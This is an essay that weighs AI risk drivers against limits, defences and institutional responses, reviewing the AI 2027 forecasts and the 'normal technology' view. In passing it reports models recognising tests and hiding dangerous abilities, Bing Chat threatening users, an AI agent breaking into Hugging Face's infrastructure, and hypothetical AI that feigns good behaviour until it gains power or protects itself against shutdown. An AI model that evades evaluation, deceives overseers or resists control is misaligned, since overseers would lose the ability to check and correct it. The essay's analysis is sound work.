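# What drives AI risk and what pushes back: an assessment of the evidence, pair by pair

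## Risk drivers, opposing forces and how to judge a pair

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software, answering scientific questions and operating computers. Many researchers think these systems are becoming dangerous. They usually point to trends rather than to any one product: models are getting larger, AI is doing more of the research behind the next model, and harmful acts are getting easier to carry out. Sceptics reply that trends run into obstacles, because data runs short, defenders have the same tools as attackers, and governments pass laws. Both can be right, so the question is which force in each pair is stronger, and for how long.

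A risk driver is a trend that, if it continues, makes serious harm from AI more likely or larger. An opposing force is a documented process that slows a risk driver or reduces the harm it does. A pair is one driver and one force that may hold it back. A pair is much easier to check than a general claim that AI is or is not under control.

### Five drivers

The most familiar driver is scaling, in which developers train larger models on more data with more training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The worry is that useful and harmful skills grow together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a system that gets better at writing code and so might also write code to copy itself.

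Automated AI research means that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Each advance could then speed up the next, so that decades of progress could happen in years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The harm would be indirect, because testers, legislators and defenders would have less time to deal with each generation of models.

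Misuse is also getting easier. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen or break into a power company's network used to need training, money and usually accomplices. Grey and Segerie argue that, with AI assistance, one motivated person could do what once took a team of experts. This harm comes from the user and can occur even when the model works exactly as its designers intended.

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The more they do alone, the harder it is for a person to step in before a failure causes damage. In the extreme case, which researchers call loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

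Competition between developers harms nobody by itself, but a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face a similar trade-off when they see AI as a strategic asset. Grey and Segerie call such races a "risk amplifier". Anything that actually reduced competition would therefore weaken the other four drivers too.

### Limits, defences and responses

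A limit is an opposing force that comes from scarcity and slows the driver itself. For example, if the mosquitoes in a town multiply every summer, a drought slows their growth by leaving them fewer pools to breed in. For AI, the scarce things are data, power, chips, money and time.

A defence reduces the harm a capability can do but leaves the capability in place, much as a window screen lets fewer mosquitoes reach people without changing how many there are. A software company builds this kind of defence when it uses an AI model to find and patch its own security holes.

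Then, after a bad July, residents complain and the council drains the ditches. This is a response, something that happens because people noticed the danger. Laws, company restrictions and public opposition are also responses.

Something counts as a response if it exists because somebody noticed a danger, regardless of how it works. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards work like a window screen, but they are a response because the developers added them to address that danger.

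The distinction matters because the three kinds fail in different ways. A drought ends, a screen doesn't stop anything smaller than its mesh, and a council may not notice the problem, agree on what to do or stay interested. Responses like the council's are also the easiest kind for a forecaster to leave out, because they don't exist yet when the forecast is made.

### Slower is not the same as stopped

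We can calculate how much a limit can achieve. A quantity that multiplies by *g* every year grows a thousandfold in ln 1000 ÷ ln *g* years. Bengio and colleagues put the recent growth of training compute at about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models, and that of training datasets at about 2.5 times a year. A thousandfold increase takes about 4.3 years at 5 times a year, compared with about 7.5 years at 2.5 times.

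A shortage severe enough to pull compute growth from the faster rate down to the slower one would halve the yearly growth factor and delay the thousandfold model by a little over three years. A millionfold increase would take twice as long at either rate, so the delay would also double. But if the supply of power stopped growth for good at a hundredfold, the thousandfold model would never arrive. People use the word "limit" for both situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from presenting evidence of a slowdown as evidence of a permanent ceiling.

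A three-year delay is worth little unless people use the time. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so a delay of that length could determine whether a law arrives before or after the systems it covers.

### Four questions and three grades

A force should be documented, meaning that somebody has observed it at work rather than reasoned that it must exist. In 2025, for example, twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks meet the criterion because anyone can read them.

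One test of a pair is whether the opposing force acts on the same quantity as the driver. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A rule about training compute does not address the part of the danger that grows this way.

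One test of an opposing force is whether it keeps pace as the driver grows. Suppose human reviewers check every action that a company's agents take. If the number of actions then grows fivefold each year and the number of reviewers grows by a tenth, after three years the reviewers can check only about one action in a hundred. Coverage falls even if the reviewers work as well as before, because their number grows much more slowly than the number of actions.

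Judging a pair includes asking whether more capable AI could remove the opposing force. This might happen to testing before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which means that dangerous abilities could go undetected. Here the driver directly weakens the opposing force, so how well testing works now is a poor guide to how well it will work later.

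How well supported a force is depends largely on the first question, whether anyone has documented it. The other three questions bear on whether the force would last. Support has three grades. A force is demonstrated if someone has measured its effect on the driver or on the driver's harm, as a doctor in the mosquito town might by counting bites in houses with and without screens. Support is partial if people have observed the force but not its effect. The safety frameworks have partial support, because evidence that such practices reduce risk in the real world remains limited. A force is argued, and so only a candidate, if nobody has documented it yet and the case for it rests on reasoning or analogy.

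A grade describes the evidence for a force, not the size of its effect, so a demonstrated force may have a tiny effect and an argued one may turn out to be decisive.

### Who has to prove what

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much evidence to require before acting on a risk. AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting may leave people exposed.

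One camp puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued more mildly that policies requiring heavy government commitment should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

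Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements to argue against them. They argue that industries have used the demand for more evidence as a delaying tactic, over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because it underrepresents harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure and because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause.

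Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to go ahead with a process rule, because duties to register models, report incidents or admit outside assessors produce the missing evidence.

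This is a good argument for reporting duties and a weaker one for anything stricter. Casper and colleagues use only historical cases in which the danger turned out to be real, but a fair test would also count the alarms that came to nothing. They also call the cost of some misdirected paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. Still, their point about disclosure applies to opposing forces as much as to risks, because developers know better than anyone how well their safeguards perform and have an interest in publishing the successes. The burden of proof falls on both sides, since many of the harms that people expect from the drivers are forecasts too. Weak support for an opposing force therefore does not by itself show that the driver outweighs it.

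### Where the two sides part ways

Grading the evidence would not help if optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what they disagree about, using interviews recorded between April 2018 and March 2026 for the Lex Fridman podcast, a series on science and technology. They used a group of language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for where the two were incompatible. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

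On existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, nearly 39%. The two sides share most of their facts and want much the same outcome, but they disagree about what leads to what.

Twelve speakers used some version of the pessimists' most common chain of reasoning, in which AI becomes far more capable than people and pursues goals that do not match human welfare. Whatever its goals, it acquires resources and protects itself, and most possible goals leave no place for humans. Ten speakers used a chain in which technology grows faster than human oversight, powerful tools reach people who cannot or will not use them safely, and accidents and abuse become more likely.

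On the other side, ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because progress so far had been narrow and gradual. Some of these forecasts are old, since the recordings begin well before ChatGPT. Eight said the danger lies in human misuse, not in AI with a will of its own. Five said designed systems lack the drive to dominate that evolution gave humans. Most of these arguments deny that the driver exists or that it leads to harm. The optimists rely less on opposing forces than one might expect. Only four of their chains of argument on existential risk rest on physical constraints or bottlenecks, and four more on human oversight and safeguards.

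Two guests illustrate the disagreement. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects everyone's AI assistant to block manipulation by other AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and notes that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, replies in effect that extinction allows no second attempt, and compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Neither is indifferent to extinction. LeCun supports his proposed defence with argument and analogy, and Yampolskiy's case against lasting control also rests on analogy.

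The same guests also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Some optimists say that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and draws attention away from more concrete problems. Pessimists answer that the absence of a past catastrophe makes people complacent, and that nobody can learn by trial and error when the first error may be fatal.

The study covers only what guests on one podcast said, so it doesn't represent experts in general or explain why the guests hold their views. Two human reviewers checked the extraction and accepted 196 of 200 argument chains without reservation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, points to a similar split. Their beliefs clustered around two pictures, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, academics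 averaged 2.9 on a five-point scale of agreement and safety researchers averaged 1.3. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and few of them were safety researchers, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the experts disagree on whether the off switch, perhaps the simplest opposing force anyone has proposed, works.

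## The view that the drivers outrun everything opposing them

Some who doubt that the off switch will work expect the other opposing forces to fail too, or to act too late to matter. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has put the most dates and numbers on this view. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reach similar conclusions with different odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the bleakest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

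Their combined argument is roughly that sceptics have predicted before that progress would stall, and it did not. They argue that developers can overcome each limit with money or engineering, and that once AI does the research, it will remove limits faster than people could. They add that governments and companies react more slowly than models improve, and that at a high enough level of capability a single failure may be permanent, so a late reaction would not help.

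### The *AI 2027* scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a story. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and progresses from there to superintelligence during 2027, with a Chinese rival some months behind.

The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, according to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, most people die within hours and drones kill the survivors. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful but not especially cheerful. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that even if developers align the AI (make it pursue the goals they intended), power by default goes to a few dozen technology magnates and American officials.

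AI 2027 is named after the year its authors thought most likely, so the many readers who took the title as a prediction were only partly right. The authors' median dates were later, because a forecast with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case.

### Failed walls and removable limits

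The evidence that forecasters have been too cautious is good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. In August 2025 Todd, already more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a prize problem in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

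Todd's scorecard is mostly about benchmarks and revenue. On GDP and employment, most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and they were right.

The past failure of predicted limits on AI progress is stronger evidence about the next limit when the limits are alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten predicted limits have all failed and that nothing distinguishes one from another. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for extrapolating from a run of identical results, gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of holding. But the drivers have to overcome every limit, and if five more lie ahead, the chance that all five fail is 11/16, or about 69%. Real limits also differ, since a shortage of training text has little in common with a shortage of electricity. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure the next limit will hold, but it doesn't justify being sure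 that the limit will fail.

So the argument also needs reasons to expect particular limits to be overcome. One is that fast-growing revenue pays for chips and power. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion by early 2026.

*AI 2027* makes an engineering argument for this view. It answers the objection that automated researchers would run short of chips by arguing that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and that algorithms account for about half of AI's growth since 2020. If half of normal progress comes from chips and half from algorithms, and the supply of chips stops growing while algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress runs at ½ × 0 + ½ × 10, or five times the normal pace. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold improvement,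 which the objection disputes because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

Whether money and engineering are enough depends on how scarce data, power and chips become, and on whether customers keep paying.

This view depends mostly on the claim that AI will take over the search for ways around limits. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), sees no clear bottlenecks, but points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence that matters most to this claim.

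The best reply, Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), argues that an AI that can do all AI research is not yet an AI that beats top experts at everything. People who expect a long wait usually think the obstacle lies between those two stages, for instance in the slow work of collecting data in fields outside AI. Evidence about the speed of research inside one AI company doesn't address that obstacle. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. However, the reply establishes less than its title suggests, because Tadepalli finds a bottleneck outside AI research plausible but does not make the case for one. The step from automated research to superintelligence is therefore unproven rather than refuted.

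### Slow institutions and permanent mistakes

Even a limit that only delays things would help if people used the time. The pessimists doubt that they will, and their own scorecard gives them some support. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared the scenario with events up to August 2026 and found that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The politics lagged further behind. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects and made getting chips a priority by mid-2026, but Lifland et al. see no sign of this. The fictional company OpenBrain has protected itself against world-class criminal hackers, while they judge that Anthropic and OpenAI have not. The scenario's largest error was about how much the public cares about AI, though they suspect they chose a bad measure, since AI seems far more prominent than a year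 ago.

So models have kept closer to the scenario's schedule than governments and security teams have. This is weak evidence because it rests on a few items from one scenario, graded by the people who wrote it. The better test is how regulation and public opposition have affected competition between developers.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the main source for the claim about permanent mistakes. They argue that developers can try out their methods only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, and that those methods must then work the first time on a stronger system. They compare this to a space probe, which nobody can reach for repairs after launch.

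Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show how much such an argument has to establish. Something must go wrong, the damage must spread, intervention must fail, and then recovery must fail. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Permanent loss of control over civilisation's direction is a separate outcome that needs its own argument, and it could happen gradually, without any disaster.

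They write the relation between capability and control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap G widens. A widening gap does not prove that control will fail, because the safeguards may still have a margin, and a gap that stays constant may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit.

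This is a fair objection to the common inference that control will be lost because capability is growing faster than control. The danger may still be large, since a safeguard that stops one chain of events may not stop others. Researchers can measure how often AI agents escape supervision today and how often overseers catch them. No one can observe in advance whether a failure at much higher capability would be permanent, so that part of the case rests on reasoning.

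### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers at all, over the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

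The group first moved its dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, its December 2025 update, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

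Then the dates came forward again. In April Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles. (A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate.) Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. These are their forecasts for the Automated Coder, with the August figures from Lifland and colleagues:

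| Forecaster | Median before April 2026 | Median in April 2026 | Median in August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | no forecast | no forecast | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The August forecasts gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the method, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, its excess doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder needs uplift *U*, then the wait in months is

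*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028. His overall forecast is earlier, partly because the doubling time shrinks in the group's full model. Nobody knows today's uplift well. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4, but they may overrate the tool. The same formula gives May 2029 if *u* is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

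In November the forecasts moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months sooner than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Three months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, had been January 2030.

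The group checked the new dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, and a later one when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods start from data about one company. The group also says it could not firmly establish why its earlier model was wrong, and keeping only the runs that fit the latest measurement does not fix the underlying fault.

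Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious about the date but almost as worried. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes a point of no return that year, and he thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates therefore account for technical limits but not for responses such as laws or a pause, so they are not evidence that those responses would fail. The project wants development to go slower than it assumes. It says companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

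### What would change their minds

The AI Futures Project has already revised its forecasts in both directions, which counts in its favour, and some of its tests are specific. Kokotajlo compares real progress with the scenario and stretches the dates to fit. In August, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, while 60% would have implied early 2028. According to the April update, if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be "a pretty good reason" to think it won't happen by then.

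The August forecasters also listed what their model might be missing. Lifland's main worries were unknown mistakes in the model and a shortage of data in areas where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. Brendan Halstead thought that weak judgment and poor alignment might hold AI back even as its narrow technical skill grew. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Cotra's conclusion holds only if the acceleration compounds, which another year of measurements should settle.

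A slower schedule should do little to change Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because their claim covers superintelligence built at any time with anything like current techniques and understanding. A much better understanding of how these systems work should change it. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would find it surprising, though "not shocking", if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

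## The view that adoption and institutions slow the effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the economy and most of society would take decades to change even if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2027. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027*. Narayanan was still defending it in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

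Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform work, so by "normal" they don't mean dull or harmless. They think people can treat AI as a tool and keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the thesis to the causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that the many steps in between each give people a chance to intervene. The thesis doesn't need progress to stall, so sceptics' wrong predictions of a stall don't count against it.

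### From better models to a changed economy

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) divides the chain into four stages, using software engineering as the example.

| Stage | In software engineering | What sets the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Models get better at writing code | Research ideas, computing power and money |
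| Products | Companies build coding agents around the models | Reliability, and the cost of errors while a product improves |
| Early adoption | Engineers learn which work to hand over and how to check it | Habits and training |
| Adaptation | Perhaps each team makes its own software and needs no software company | Laws and the way firms organise work |

New methods take longer to become products when errors can do serious harm. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play against itself as often as its developers liked. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle harder roads and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each round put people at risk.

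People also take time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adaptation takes longest because no user can do it alone. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems caused by the delay in replacing it are obvious.

An invented example shows why people who hold this view worry little about the pace of research. Suppose a change in how people work needs one year of research, two of product development, five for people to learn the product and twenty for firms and laws to catch up, 28 years in all. If AI made the research instantaneous, the change would still take 27 years. That figure is too high if AI also shortens the later stages.

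The historical model for this view is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, which drove the machines through belts and gears. When electricity came, owners at first replaced only the engine and gained little. Electric power can be delivered wherever the work is, so they could also rearrange their factories around production lines. The gains came once they had done this, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. That took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central generating station.

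This is a single case, and an important difference is that an AI model can at least draft a plan for redesigning the factory, which a motor could not do. Someone still has to agree to the plan, pay for it and retrain the staff.

### Caution where mistakes hurt people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work with colleagues, they listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because developers struggle to test a complicated model for every situation in which it will be used.

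Their main example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old patient records, a prescription signaled that the patient had sepsis. But a warning is useful only before the doctor decides to prescribe antibiotics, when that signal isn't available yet.

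The sepsis case gives hospitals a reason to adopt such tools slowly, but it isn't evidence that they do, since many were already using the tool when outside researchers measured how badly it performed. The list of 50 uses is better evidence of slow adoption, though it covers only one kind of software. Regulators enforce part of the delay, for instance through the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. That part is a response that a government could withdraw.

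### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the companies that build and deploy AI to prevent accidents, because these companies lose business when their systems fail. They rely on regulation where that incentive is too weak. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering to having a person approve every action, because that person soon starts approving actions without checking them. These methods include circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", which limits a system's access to what its task requires.

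They regard arms races as an old problem. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all competed by neglecting safety, and they say this stopped when regulation made companies bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. They concede that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a news feed than a crash to a car. For competition between countries, they compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because accidents mostly hurt the country that was careless. The comparison works only because they leave out military AI, where governments have the strongest reason to race.

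On misuse, they argue that a model cannot reliably distinguish a request for a marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, because the request need not reveal what the email is for. Training models to refuse harmful requests therefore hinders casual offenders at best. They think the main defences belong at later stages of an attack, in email filters, browsers and staff training, or in the screening of orders for biological materials.

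Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can do harm without the slow work of reorganising a company. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse. Their optimism about misuse depends instead on the claim that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could determine whether it is. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it make important decisions.

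An AI that behaves well only until it has power would pass early, low-stakes trials. "AI as Normal Technology" treats this kind of deception as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect. But models are getting better at recognising tests, as Bengio and colleagues reported, so good behaviour in low-stakes trials is weaker evidence than the paperclip example suggests.

### Why they oppose keeping AI in few hands

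Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, since many organisations publish their methods and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore delay access by only months. Relying on a few models also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, one worm could infect huge numbers of computers because they all ran Windows.

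The history of cybersecurity gives this argument some support. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response to the first internet worms. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Free tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match became central to defenders' work. The transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

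Kapoor and Narayanan also give the main reason to doubt that resilience will arrive in time. Much of it depends on governments for legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they say the US federal government is bad at all three. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. They also accept that some resilience measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend those cautiously.

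The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but not their view of the risks. By their account, his reason is that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee. As the guide points out, someone can consistently accept only half of the thesis, because the two halves rest on largely different arguments.

### Where critics push back

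The thesis is hardest to defend for AI that is used only inside the company that built it. The company can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as it works, without having to persuade customers or replace many old procedures, and this is how AI comes to speed up AI research. Narayanan replies that AI that improves itself will not automatically transform the economy, because progress in the lab does not remove the bottlenecks outside it. A new medical treatment, for example, still needs clinical trials that can take 10–15 years and involve thousands of patients.

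The view that adoption and institutions slow AI's effects works better for the economy than for danger. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. OpenAI said the agent ran on models it was testing internally, including one it had not released, according to *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* (2026). The break-in didn't require any customer to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that risks arise "primarily" from deployment, so one incident doesn't refute them. But if developers keep their most capable models in-house for months, a theory about adoption by everyone else misses some of the danger.

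Another objection is that software spreads faster than factory motors, since a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". For instance, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They admit that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

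Even for software engineers, who adopted agents early, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If agents do the coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes, a project takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%, of the time it took before. Instantaneous coding would only bring that down to 67%.

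theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a pseudonymous blogger's essay, attacks the assumption that nothing else changes. On this account the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train models on the recordings. If that works for planning and testing software, the other two thirds of the job will shrink too. It would do less to hurry courts and safety regulators, whose slowness is partly deliberate.

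It is also hard to say what would prove the thesis wrong. Its proponents say that many readers find it "almost tautological", and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They told the *AI 2027* team that 2027 would look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because people's choices could lead to very different futures. They offer the thesis as advice as well as a prediction, so if people lost control of AI, its defenders could say that nobody had followed the advice.

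As a partial answer, they are turning their test suite for AI agents into an early warning system that should show when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If agents pass those thresholds, it will be much easier to see whether barriers outside the technology still slow its effects. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

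### Predictions that events can test

This view's economic predictions have held so far. As Kapoor and Narayanan report, Thompson found in May 2026 that GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These results barely favor this view over the opposing one, because most forecasters expected the same. In July Narayanan said that adaptation had not really started even in software engineering. If adaptation takes decades, as he expects, a slow start cannot confirm the thesis, although a sudden transformation could refute it.

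The predictions about AI research have held up less well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI development and thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Ten months later Narayanan called recursive self-improvement achievable in the lab, at least for qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) found that agents still fell short on less clear-cut problems. Automation's role has grown gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests it is growing faster than they expected.

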